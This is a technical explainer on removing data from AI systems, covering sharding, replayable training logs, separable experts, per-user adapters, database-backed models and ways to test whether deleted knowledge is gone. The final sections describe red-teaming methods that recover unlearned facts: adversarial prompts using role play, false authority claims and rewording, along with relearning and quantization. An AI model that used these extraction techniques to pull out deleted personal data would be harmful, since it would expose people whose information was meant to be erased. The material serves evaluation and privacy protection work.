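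*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same original model. The paper also describes a method in which the teacher only helps select existing data. A model's lineage record should therefore name every model that wrote or selected its training data, as well as the model that supplied its starting weights.

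### A record of which model came from which

A derivation graph can cover models as well as memories. Suppose the clinic's first model, trained on patient messages, is called the records model, and the clinic has built three others from it. To erase m2, the clinic would work down the graph:

| Model | Parents | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Records model | A downloaded base model and the patient messages | Retrain from the base model without m2, or unlearn m2 |
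| Booking model | The records model and appointment data | Repeat the appointment training on the new records model |
| Joint model | The records model and a partner hospital's model | Merge again, using the new records model |
| Phone model | A small base model and answers written by the records model | Generate new answers and train again from the small base model |

An operator who runs the same unlearning procedure on each copy has to choose the settings and test the result separately for each one. The booking model has had another stage of training since it learned m2, so the findings of Yu and colleagues suggest that it could respond differently from the other copies.

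As with memories, a link in this graph shows only that a model could have inherited something from m2. The phone model may have learned nothing about the patient, and a test might justify leaving it in use. The record should identify each model by a fingerprint of its file, as the edit log does, because people can rename a model or publish it without naming its parents.

Some copies will be out of the clinic's reach. If the partner hospital merged the records model into its own, the clinic can ask the hospital to repeat the merge, but Xu and colleagues note that an outside party's acknowledgement does not verify removal. They recommend listing known copies that the operator cannot inspect as untested, and disclosing unknown lineage separately. If the clinic has published the records model's weights, anyone may have built on them, and the clinic's record of descent will cover only the copies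 that people have told it about.

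## Building models so that data can be removed later

Unlearning methods change a trained model that was not designed for deletion. A developer who expects erasure requests can prepare for them before training in four ways: train separate models on separate parts of the data, log the training so that software can repeat it without the deleted examples, confine the data to a removable part of the model, or keep facts in a database outside the weights. Some of these designs guarantee exact deletion, and others only approximate it. None helps with data that a conventional model has already learned.

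### Separate models for separate shards

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The operator divides the training data into shards, with each example in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each. To classify an image, for example, the software takes a majority vote of the models' answers. To delete an example, the operator removes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model.

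Dividing each shard into slices saves more time. The software trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. If m2 is in the last slice, the clinic can return to the checkpoint before it and repeat only the end of the training, but if m2 is in the first slice, the clinic has to retrain that shard's whole model.

In the toy model with two weights, sharding makes deletion exact but predictions less accurate. A model trained on example A alone ends at (1, 0), and a model trained on example B alone ends at (1.5, 1.5). To delete A, the operator discards the first model and keeps the second, which was never trained on A. Before the deletion, however, the average of the two models' predictions was 1.25 for A and 2 for B, while a single model trained on both examples would have predicted the correct answers, 1 and 3.

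SISA therefore achieves strict retrain equivalence, but to another sharded system rather than to a single model trained on all the data.

### The cost of a deletion with 20 shards

One deletion from a system with 20 equal shards retrains one model, about a twentieth of the original work. Several deletions may fall in the same shard or in different ones. A given shard escapes one random deletion with probability 19/20, and escapes k of them with probability 0.95ᵏ. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

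shards hit = 20 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ)

| Random deletions handled together | Shards hit, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 19.1 |

Handling twenty deletions together takes 64% of the work of a full retraining. If the clinic handled them one at a time, each would take a twentieth of a full retraining, so all twenty would take about one. A conventional model would need 20 full retrainings. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stopped saving time once the number of requests reached about three times the number of shards, which matches the last row of the table.

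They measured the savings with 20 shards of 50 slices each. The last column compares SISA's accuracy with that of a single model trained on everything.

| Task | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet (a large set of photographs) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

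The large loss on ImageNet, like the toy model's errors, occurs because each model is trained on too little data for a difficult task. Starting every model from one already trained on other images reduced the loss to about 2 points. However, the deletion guarantee then does not cover the data used to train that starting model.

The survey *SoK* (2026) points out that more shards make each deletion faster but give the operator more models to train and maintain. The storage and special training software required are a serious obstacle for language models. Another survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), concludes that designs like SISA are rarely practical for modern language models.

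### Grouping data that people will delete together

The calculation above assumes that deletions are random, but a patient who leaves the clinic may want all her messages erased. If the clinic had assigned each message to a random shard, her request could affect most of the shards. The clinic should instead put all of a patient's records in one shard, together with the summaries and profile entries derived from them. The derivation graph shows which records belong together.

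Software can also try to predict which examples people will delete together. In *IDSISA*, S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) grouped similar examples and tended to put the most influential ones in each group into the same shard. They report that a typical deletion request affects eight or nine of ten shards under random assignment. With grouping, they report two to four in one part of the paper and four or five in another.

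Retraining fewer shards did not save much time, though. Compared with SISA, deletion times ranged from 6.7% shorter to 6.4% longer, depending on the model. For one image classifier, a deletion took 81 minutes, while the initial training of all ten shards had taken about 60. The grouping also relied on a model trained on all the data, so the deleted examples had influenced how the others were assigned to shards.

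IDSISA adds a step to recover some of the accuracy that sharding loses. When a deletion requires a shard's model to be retrained, the new model learns partly from its own shard's data and partly from the outputs of models for unaffected shards. It therefore depends indirectly on data in those other shards. Suppose the model for shard 3 learns from the model for shard 5, and a patient in shard 5 later asks for erasure. Retraining only shard 5's model would leave shard 3 with a model that had learned indirectly from her data.

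S K and colleagues solve this the way an external memory handles derived records. They keep a graph of which model taught which, and when data is deleted from a shard, they retrain that shard's model and every model that learned from it, directly or indirectly. They prove that this keeps the deleted examples out of every later computation, over any sequence of requests. However, sharing knowledge between shards makes them less isolated, so a deletion can require more retraining.

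### A training log that software can replay

An operator who wants a single model can instead record the training run in enough detail to repeat it. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, did this for further training of existing language models. Training software processes examples in small groups called microbatches, and the log holds one 32-byte entry for each:

| Field | Bytes | What it is for |
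|---|---|---|
| Tag computed from the example identifiers | 8 | Checking that the right examples are in the right order |
| Random seed | 8 | Reproducing the random choices |
| Learning rate | 4 | Reproducing the size of each change to the weights |
| Step number | 4 | Showing which update the microbatch belongs to |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Checking the size of the group |
| Flags | 2 | Marking where the software updates the weights |
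| Checksum | 4 | Detecting a damaged entry |

A separate list holds the full identifiers of the examples. The software also saves checkpoints, which include the optimizer's state. The optimizer is the part of the training program that uses past gradients to calculate how to change the weights.

To delete m2, the clinic would:

1. Use the list to find the first microbatch that contained m2.
2. Load the latest checkpoint from before that point.
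3. Make a copy of the training data without m2.
4. Repeat the rest of the run with the same order, seeds and learning rates, and put a placeholder with zero weight wherever m2 appeared.

The placeholder is a fixed dummy text with zero weight, so it adds nothing to the loss and the model learns nothing from it. It keeps every other example in its original position. Without it, later examples would move into different microbatches, with different random numbers and rounding. The method also sums the losses in a group instead of averaging them, because averaging would give the remaining examples more weight when one is removed.

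Without these rules, "the model trained without m2" could mean several different models. In tests with 160 million weights, Abdullah X also tried dropping the deleted examples from their microbatches and, separately, repacking the remaining examples into new microbatches. Each method produced different weights from a replay with placeholders. Both are valid, but an operator who promises an exact match has to specify which training run the result should match.

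### The bit-for-bit match

The largest test used Pythia 2.8B, an open language model. Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the training records, 1,013 out of 20,256, and replayed the training on the remaining data. A reference run kept the deleted records but gave them zero weight. All 2,775,208,960 parameters of the two models matched bit for bit, and so did the optimizer states. The two runs shared most of their code, so the match would not reveal a mistake in that code.

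An exact match also does not show what the model can still answer. In another test, Llama 3.2 1B was trained on the 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, and the replay left out 400 of them. Its scores on the deleted questions barely changed. The study has no scores from before the training, so the model may never have learned those facts well enough for the deletion to lower its scores.

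### How much of the run a deletion repeats

A deletion late in the training order needs only a short replay, but many deletions at random points are almost as expensive as starting again. Suppose the run goes through the data once, with a checkpoint available just before any example. If m deletions fall at random points, they divide the run into m + 1 stretches with the same average length. The software can skip only the stretch before the earliest deletion, which averages 1/(m + 1) of the run. The expected replay is therefore:

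replay ≈ 1 − 1/(m + 1) = m/(m + 1)

One random deletion requires repeating half the training run on average, and 20 require repeating 95.2% of it. With 20 shards, the same 20 deletions would require 64% of the computation of a full retraining, even without the savings from slices.

The measured times fit this calculation. In the Pythia 2.8B test, the earliest deleted record came near the start of the run, so the replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original 3,183. When the deleted 1% all came late in the smaller model's run, the software could start from step 750 of 1,266 and repeat only 41% of the steps.

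Replay requires more computation when training makes several passes over the data, because every example appears in the first pass. With five passes, deleting one random example would mean repeating about 90% of the run on average. Operators could save time by training last on the data people are most likely to withdraw.

The method works only if the log starts before the model trains on the data. Abdullah X started from finished public models, so the guarantee covers only the later training. All the exact matches came from runs on a single graphics processor with fixed software and settings. Large models train on many processors, which can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore the rounding. Nobody has yet shown an exact match for this method in that setting.

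For Pythia 2.8B, the log entries and the list of identifiers took 4.1 megabytes, while one checkpoint took 11.1 gigabytes. Checkpoints saved after m2 first appeared also carry its influence, so the clinic would have to delete them and save new ones during the replay. The study tested only one deletion request per run and did not test this cleanup. The list still contains the deleted example's identifier, so identifiers should not reveal who wrote the messages.

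### Experts trained by different data owners

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps each owner's data in a separate part of the model. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer has several feed-forward parts, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Developers usually train all the experts together. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, trained them separately:

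1. They trained a public model with 7 billion weights on web text that anyone may use.
2. For each restricted dataset, they made a model with two experts, both copied from the public model. They froze one copy and the rest of the shared model, and trained the other copy on the restricted data.
3. They also trained a list of numbers for each new expert, which the router uses to judge whether a token suits it.
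4. They combined the experts and their lists into one model, without further joint training.

This is possible because each new expert is trained alongside the same frozen public expert, so the new experts can later be combined without having been trained together. In a test with four experts, leaving out this preparation lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

To remove a dataset, the operator deletes its expert and the matching list. The guarantee is strict because no other part of the model trained on that data. An optional last step, tuning the router after the experts are combined, weakens the guarantee slightly. For this step, Shi and colleagues used public texts that resembled each restricted dataset. A classifier that had seen the restricted data chose these texts, so a removed dataset could still have a small indirect effect on the router. Operators can keep the guarantee strict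 by skipping this step or repeating it after each removal. Skipping it lowered the final model's average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

### What the experts add and what removal takes away

Shi and colleagues report that FlexOlmo improved on the public model by an average of 41% in relative terms. In their full test, the average score rose by less, from 42.4 to 52.4, or 24%. FlexOlmo improved most where the public model was weakest, raising mathematics scores from 8.2 to 48.5 and programming scores from 1.1 to 17.2.

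Keeping the datasets apart also lowers performance somewhat. In the test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Running several experts for each token is also slower than running an ordinary model. A version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much computation to produce an answer as a comparable 7-billion-weight model.

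When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news articles, but its performance on other tasks hardly changed. The loss is fairly easy to predict, but it covers the whole dataset. If the clinic had contributed an expert trained on all its messages, removing that expert would erase m2 and all the other messages. To delete m2 alone, the clinic would retrain its expert without it, and the other owners would not have to do anything. In FlexOlmo, each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, compared with a trillion for the public model.

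An expert can still reveal its training data while it is part of the model. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and tested whether they would continue the text almost word for word. FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on the dataset.

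### Modules for sensitive subjects

Sometimes a developer wants to remove a subject, such as virology, rather than a particular owner's data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They wanted one model that could share its knowledge of virology with approved researchers and withhold it from everyone else.

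Each feed-forward layer in GRAM has a large core and several small modules, one per subject. When the model trains on a text labelled "virology", both the core and the virology module process it. This training always updates the virology module, but updates the core and the other shared weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most virology-specific knowledge therefore collects in the module, and switching the module off removes that knowledge.

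The result is an approximation because the core learns from virology texts too. Less obviously, what a module has learned can also affect changes to the core, because the software switches on a random module during some of the training on general text so that the core gets used to working with it. Switching off the module would therefore not guarantee that a particular paper had been erased.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering, which trains a separate model without the unwanted texts. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict a subject's texts equally well, so a score of 0.6 matches the ordinary model after 60% of its training. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 and filtering 0.96 on subjects meant to be kept. On one removed subject, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Even a filtered model scores well above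 zero, because general text teaches it most of the language that any subject uses.

GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. It needed a fifth of the computation because one training run covered five combinations of subjects, while filtering needed a separate run for each. Removal with GRAM was also harder to reverse than unlearning. After unlearning, further training on a small sample of the removed subject restored most of the lost performance.

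GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when the developers labelled only half the data. Filtering then leaves many unwanted texts in the general training set, and it scored 0.85 on removed subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. One explanation is that once a module specialises in labelled virology texts, it also takes up most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled ones, but the researchers have not tested this directly. A clinic with incomplete provenance records might find this useful, although the labels here identify subjects, not people.

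The experiments measured only how well models predict text, not whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Where subjects overlap, as vaccine research and virology do, it may be impossible to remove one and keep the other intact.

### One adapter for each user

A smaller removable part can hold what a model learns about one person. Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026), in *Separable Expert Architecture*, describe a design from Microsoft AI with a frozen base model and four shared adapters for subjects such as programming. An adapter is a small set of added weights, trained with LoRA. Each user also has a private directory of 2 to 5 megabytes, which contains:

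- a personal adapter, trained on answers that the user prefers
- numbers that steer the style of the model's answers
- numbers that make the system favour certain subject adapters

The software keeps every shared weight frozen while it trains a user's personal adapter. When the user asks a question, the software combines that user's files with the shared parts. To remove the user from the model, the operator deletes the directory that holds those files.

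This guarantee is strict as long as the rule holds, because nothing learned from the user enters a shared weight. The clinic could give each patient an adapter and, if a patient asked to erase only m2, retrain her adapter on her other messages, which would be much less work than retraining the records model. But if the records model had already learned from a patient's data, giving her an adapter would not remove what it had learned, and Schneider and colleagues point out that nobody can add the design to such a model afterwards.

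Before deleting a directory, the system runs without it and compares the answers with those of a model that has no user files. The comparison passed in 82% of cases for Phi-3.5-mini and 89% for Llama-3.1-8B. These pass rates are weak evidence about deletion because the same weights and code produce both sets of answers, so the differences come from random choices in generating text. When the researchers allowed differences of three times the normal variation instead of twice, the pass rates rose to 97% and 99%. The test would also not detect a copy of the directory in a backup.

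The experiments used four invented users, each interested in a different subject, so they did not test the harder case of similar users. Small adapters limit how much the model can learn about someone. A directory also gathers that information in one place, where a thief could copy it and perhaps use it with the same public base model. When the operator replaces the base model, it must retrain every personal adapter, so it needs to keep the users' data.

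### Facts that the model looks up

The designs above still store data in weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to leave specific facts in a database, in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Later work calls these limited-memory language models.

They first used a model to find facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. Each fact became a database row with an entity, a relation and a value, giving 54.6 million rows. The software then inserted a database lookup into the text before each value. In a drug leaflet, for example, the words "the usual dose of drug A is" would be followed by a lookup for "drug A, usual dose" and then the answer, "10 mg".

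The training text includes "10 mg", but the software leaves those tokens out of the loss. This trains the model to write the right lookup and continue the sentence correctly, without training it to predict the dose. When someone asks a question, the model writes a lookup, software finds the closest match in the database, and the model continues from the returned value.

This differs from adding an external memory to an ordinary model, which may have learned the same facts in its weights. The clinic could correct drug A's dose in the database, as it would any other record.

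Deletion is just as simple. To make the model forget 5% of the authors in the TOFU benchmark, Zhao and colleagues deleted the matching rows. A statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model trained without these authors, and deleting the rows did not harm the model's other abilities. NPO, the unlearning method used for comparison, made the model less useful.

### What stays in the weights of a limited-memory model

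The training method discourages the model from memorising facts but does not prevent it. If the software fails to mark a fact in one document, the model trains on it in the usual way. Switching off the database shows roughly how much the model has memorised. On T-REx, a test in which models complete factual statements, a model with 382 million weights scored 58.1% with its database and 38.5% without it, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 52.0%. Some of the 38.5% may be good guesses from the wording of the statements, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts remain in the weights. Raeesi and Roed examine these remaining facts more closely in an independent audit.

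The guarantee therefore covers the database row but not what the model learned from the unmarked words around the facts in the document. If the clinic used this method on patient messages, deleting the dose from the database would leave the effects of the rest of m2 in the weights.

The design also requires a model to mark up the whole training set, and each lookup adds tokens to both training and answers. A lookup can fetch the wrong row. Each fact has to be written as an entity, a relation and a value, which suits "drug A, usual dose, 10 mg" better than a description of how a patient's symptoms developed.

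### Free-form facts with a source

*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer version, removes this restriction. Its database stores short pieces of text copied exactly from the training documents, and each entry links to its source document. The model requests a fact by producing a marker instead of writing a query, and the software uses the model's internal numbers at that point to find the entry with the closest embedding.

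During training, the model still learns to predict the text outside the marked facts. It also learns to search, because it is trained to produce similar numbers for a gap in a document and a question with the same answer, such as "What is the usual dose of drug A?", and different numbers for unrelated questions.

The method also works on web pages. Adding a large collection of them to the Wikipedia text increased the database from about 240 million entries to 2.2 billion. A Co-LMLM model with 360 million weights answered 21.7% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a difficult test of short facts, which is similar to GPT-4o mini's score. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 1.3%, and Co-LMLM scored 0.5% with its database switched off.

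On TOFU, deleting database entries again passed the statistical test without reducing the model's usefulness. The source links could also help an operator who is asked to delete a document find every entry copied from it. But if other leaflets state the same dose, the model will probably still find it.

On PopQA, a test about lesser-known people and things, most of Co-LMLM's errors came from retrieving the wrong entry. The researchers had to compress the larger index to fit it in memory. They also leave open how to keep the index usable after further training, which can change the numbers the model uses to search. An operator who fine-tunes the model might therefore have to rebuild billions of entries.

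### A store that adds and subtracts

The last design stores many facts in the same numbers, as weights do, but can still remove a single fact exactly. In *Kathleen Remembers*, Fountzoulas (2026) added such a store to a small language model that processes text one byte at a time. The store is a list of 2,048 numbers that the model fills in as it reads, not during training.

For each byte, the software computes a key from the bytes before it, combines the key with the byte to make a list of 2,048 numbers, and adds that list to the store. A small trained filter determines how strongly the software writes each byte. To recall a byte, the software combines the store with the current key, which recovers the byte that followed the same text earlier.

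The software records facts only by adding to the store, so it can remove a fact by subtracting what that fact added. Suppose one fact adds (3, 1) to an empty two-number store and another adds (2, 5). The store then contains (5, 6), and neither fact is stored separately. Subtracting (3, 1) leaves (2, 5), exactly what the store would contain if the model had read only the second fact.

In a test with five facts hidden in filler text, the model recalled 82.5% of the bytes correctly. After Fountzoulas subtracted one fact, recall of that fact fell to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected by chance, while recall of the others was 84.1%. The results were almost the same for texts four times as long as those in training.

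The same operation also traces an answer to its source. For each byte that the model got right, Fountzoulas subtracted the stored facts one at a time and checked which subtraction lowered that byte's score the most. This identified the correct source every time, whereas training-data attribution can only estimate the link between an answer and its source.

This kind of subtraction does not work on ordinary weights because the change each example causes depends on the examples before it. In the toy model, training on A changes the weights by (1, 0) if A comes first and by (−0.5, 0) if it comes after B. In the additive store, a fact's contribution depends only on its text and the few bytes before it.

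To subtract a fact, the operator needs its exact text, so the source record must be kept until the deletion is complete. In a variant for long texts, each new write slightly weakens everything already in the store, so the operator would also have to work out how much the fact had weakened. The models in these tests had only about 200,000 weights. In a larger model that processed whole words, the store added little, because the words around a repeated mention are rarely the same. The design therefore demonstrates exact deletion from shared numbers, but it does not replace the memory of a large language model.

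### Choosing a design

For the clinic, the safest choice is to keep patients' facts in external memory and train only on text that contains no patient data. If it needs a model that learns from patients, one adapter per patient fits the deletion requests it is likely to receive. Shards, replay and separate experts are better for data that has to shape the whole model. Every design also needs a provenance record made before or during training, because the operator must know which part of the system learned from m2.

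| Design | What a deletion involves | Guarantee | Main cost or limit | Record the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shards (SISA) | Retraining the models whose shards contained the data | Strict, for the sharded system | Less accurate on difficult tasks; many models to store | Shard and slice of each example |
| Replayable log | Repeating the run from an earlier checkpoint | Strict, for the same run with the data blanked out | Nearly a full run after many random deletions; shown only on one processor | Order, seeds, settings and checkpoints from the start |
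| Separate experts (FlexOlmo) | Removing one expert | Strict for a whole dataset, if nobody tuned the router with its help | Removes everything the expert learned; slower answers | Dataset behind each expert |
| Subject modules (GRAM) | Switching off one module | Approximate, because the core also learns from the data | Does not isolate single documents or people | Subject labels, at least for part of the data |
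| Per-user adapters | Deleting one user's directory | Strict, if the user's data never entered shared weights | Limited learning; tested on four invented users | User behind each adapter, and all copies of it |
| Limited-memory models | Deleting database entries | Strict for the entries, approximate for the weights | Marking up all training text; lookup errors | Source document of each entry |
| Additive store | Subtracting one fact's contribution | Exact for the store | Tested only in very small models | Exact text of the fact and how strongly the software wrote it |

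## Testing whether deleted knowledge is gone

When the clinic tells the patient that it has erased m2, it could mean that the record is gone, that the assistant no longer gives the information, or that nobody can recover the information from the system. Each claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The record is gone | A search of every store, index, cache, log and backup for m2 and its closure | Other records or the weights hold the same information |
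| The system no longer gives the answer | Questions in varied wording, put to this system and to a copy that never received m2 | The information is still there but harder to reach |
| Nobody can recover the information | Recovery attempts with full access to the files and weights, and a record of how the deletion worked | A method that nobody tried would succeed |

The clinic should test for a detail that only m2 contained, such as the start date, 1 June. The dose is a poor test because the pharmacy record also gives it. The assistant might still guess the date, so the clinic also needs to know how often an assistant that never received m2 would give it.

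### Agents that never received the secret

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with pairs of agents. For each invented secret, one agent received a message containing it and the other a neutral message. Everything else was the same, including the model, the background records and the questions. The software wrote a summary of each agent's messages, deleted the message that differed, and asked both agents for the secret.

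Let R be 1 if an agent gives the secret exactly and 0 if it does not. For N pairs, the recovery that the exposure caused is:

gap = (1/N) × sum over all pairs of (R for the exposed agent − R for the control)

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, one question recovered the secret from 68% of 200 exposed agents and from none of the controls. In another 200 pairs with unfamiliar types of secret, the rates were 64% for exposed agents and zero for controls.

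These figures do not predict how often a commercial assistant would leak deleted information. The software made each summary by joining the messages word for word, kept it after the original message was deleted, and put the whole memory into the prompt, so the prompt usually still contained the secret. When the memory contained only separate messages and no summary, deleting the message left nothing to recover.

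The question also missed some secrets that were still there. The exposed agent's summary stated the whole secret in 150 of the first 200 pairs, but the question recovered only 136 of those secrets. A script of up to ten questions raised the overall recovery rate from 68% to 73.5%.

### Secrets rebuilt from their parts

In another experiment, each secret combined a region, a code word and a number by a public rule. Saleh and colleagues varied what remained in memory after the deletion. The table gives the recovery rates for two sets of 104 pairs per model.

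| What remained in memory | Qwen | Mistral | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole secret | 54%, 59% | 100%, 72% | 96%, 97% |
| All three parts, in separate records | 82%, 62% | 99%, 86% | 92%, 92% |
| Nothing from the deleted message, after closure deletion | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The region and the code word only | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When the parts of the secret were in separate records, a text search for it would have found nothing, but the models rebuilt it in 62% to 99% of cases. Similarly, if the clinic searched its files for "1 June", it could miss two notes that together give that date, one saying the dose changed on the first of the month and another saying it changed in June.

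Closure deletion reduced recovery to zero for all three models. The software had a complete set of provenance links and rebuilt the summaries by a fixed rule, so the result does not show what happens when links are missing or a language model writes the summaries.

When the number was missing, no agent could give the whole secret, but 69 to 104 of the 104 replies in each set still contained the region. A test that counts only complete answers would miss this.

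### False zeros

A mismatch in the answer format also hid disclosures. The original prompt asked the model to put its answer in one field of a structured reply, but the scoring program read a different one. Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero, as if the deletion had worked. When Saleh and colleagues repeated this setup and saved the replies, they found the secret in 77 of 104 replies from Mistral and 78 of 104 from Phi-3. When the prompt and the scoring program used the same field, the scores rose to 72% and 75%. They had not saved the replies from the earliest runs, so they could not check whether those also contained disclosures.

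Matching the formats lowered Qwen's score from 70% to 62%, so the format can affect what a model answers as well as how a program scores it.

Even if a small test correctly records no recoveries, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. If none of 50 attempts recovers it, the 95% confidence interval for the true recovery rate extends up to 7.1%. With 200 attempts, the upper limit falls to 1.8%.

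Testing can also put the secret back into memory. If the clinic's assistant saves the test conversation, it may store the start date again. Saleh and colleagues compared agents that saved a recovered secret with identical agents that did not. In a new conversation, 76 of 76 Qwen agents that had saved the secret repeated it, compared with 64 of 76 that had not. The other two models showed little or no increase. To avoid storing the secret again, the clinic should run its tests on a copy of the store and delete the copy afterwards.

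After a deletion, ordinary questions can miss more of what is still recoverable. In a benchmark of secrets implied by other messages, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of recoverable secrets that the assistant failed to give when asked normally. For the store that retrieves single messages, this share was 5% to 9% before deletion, 39% to 42% after it, and 76% to 82% after the additional cleanup. Cleanup removes the evidence that a search finds easily, so later searches often miss what is left. A reviewer should therefore also give the model the surviving records directly.

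### Separating the weights from the database

A system with both a database and trained weights can answer from either. Raeesi and Roed separated the two in a limited-memory model. They asked about each fact in three conditions: with the full database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and retrieval switched off. For each deleted fact f, they recorded two values:

- L(f) is 1 if the model gives the deleted answer with retrieval off, and 0 otherwise. This measures leakage from the weights.
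- R(f) is 1 if the model gives the deleted answer with retrieval on but not with it off, and 0 otherwise. This measures answers that depend on the remaining records.

The share of deleted facts that the model still gets right with retrieval on is:

still right = average L + average R − c/n

Here n is the number of deleted facts, and c is the number that the model gets right only with retrieval off. L includes those c facts even though the model gets them wrong in normal use, so the formula subtracts them. Suppose the clinic deletes 100 facts. The model still gets one right with retrieval on and off, six only with retrieval on, and one only with retrieval off. The average of L is 2%, the average of R is 6%, and the share of deleted facts the model still gets right in normal use is 2 + 6 − 1 = 7%.

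L averaged 0.11% over 12,228 deletions. Answers rebuilt from neighbouring records were more common. The model still got 0.7% of deleted facts right with its original database, and up to 13.6% with small databases that Raeesi and Roed built to make deletion harder. In one of the small databases, they deleted the record giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. The model then retrieved a record giving the same city as the seat of the US government and answered correctly.

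Raeesi and Roed deleted every record that stated the same fact under another name, and the retrieval logs showed that none remained. The software returned the closest surviving record even when it was a poor match. A system that returned nothing in such cases might rebuild fewer answers.

The 13.6% is an average over three subjects with very different results. For countries, the model rebuilt 23% to 46% of the deleted answers, depending on how the question was worded. For politicians, it rebuilt none, but it had answered almost nothing correctly even with the full database, so those questions could not test deletion. A reviewer needs to confirm that the system could answer the test questions before the deletion.

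The 0.11% probably understates what the weights contain, because it counts only exact matches, so a long answer that included the right fact would count as a failure. For one set of prompts about countries, no answer matched exactly with retrieval off, but the outputs contained on average 18% of the words in the correct answers. Some of these words may have appeared by chance. The earlier test by Zhao and colleagues with the database switched off also suggested that more remains in the weights, although it used different facts and scoring.

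### Relearning some facts to recover others

An ordinary model has no database to switch off, so a reviewer has to test the weights in other ways. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition of removal. Suppose Y is the answer to a question, θ is the model's original weights and U(θ) is its weights after unlearning. The information is gone if:

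I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the clinic, the definition means that the unlearned weights would be the same, apart from chance variation, if the patient's new dose had started on 8 June instead of 1 June. Someone with the weights could then only guess the date.

Nobody can compute this directly for a language model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test to approximate it:

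1. Choose facts that do not help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on some of the facts, called T.
4. Ask about the remaining facts, called V.

If the answers to V come back, they must have been in the weights, because T does not contain them. Deeb and Roger measured the result with a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

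The experiments used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers. In unlearned models that kept most of their other abilities, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% for every method.

The questions were multiple choice with four options, so a model that had lost the information would still get about 25% right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 31%. A rate of 88% is well above that.

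Deeb and Roger also found signs that facts taught by fine-tuning are harder to recover after unlearning than facts from pretraining. Benchmarks such as TOFU teach a model invented facts through fine-tuning, so they may overstate how well unlearning removes knowledge from pretraining.

Compressing a model can bring back deleted facts without any retraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded the weights of unlearned models to 4 bits each. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before rounding and 83% after. These methods change the weights so little that many can round to the same values as the original model's weights. A reviewer should therefore test the compressed version if that is what people use.

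### High forgetting scores beside high recovery rates

More recent tests use adversarial prompts, which are designed to get answers that plain questions do not. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tried such prompts on models that had unlearned two of TOFU's invented authors. The prompts used role play, false claims of authority, rewording and unfinished texts. One model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed, and another judged how much of the correct answer each reply revealed.

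The table lists the recovery rates alongside "forget quality", the usual TOFU score. The score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a statistical test of how closely the unlearned model's behaviour resembles that of a model trained only on the retain set.

| Method | Forget quality | Recovered by adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also trains on plausible false answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
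| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | Not reported | 87.5% |

By these figures, unlearning barely reduced what a determined user could extract. In some cases the information was clearly still in the model. One unlearned model repeated word for word a sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing.

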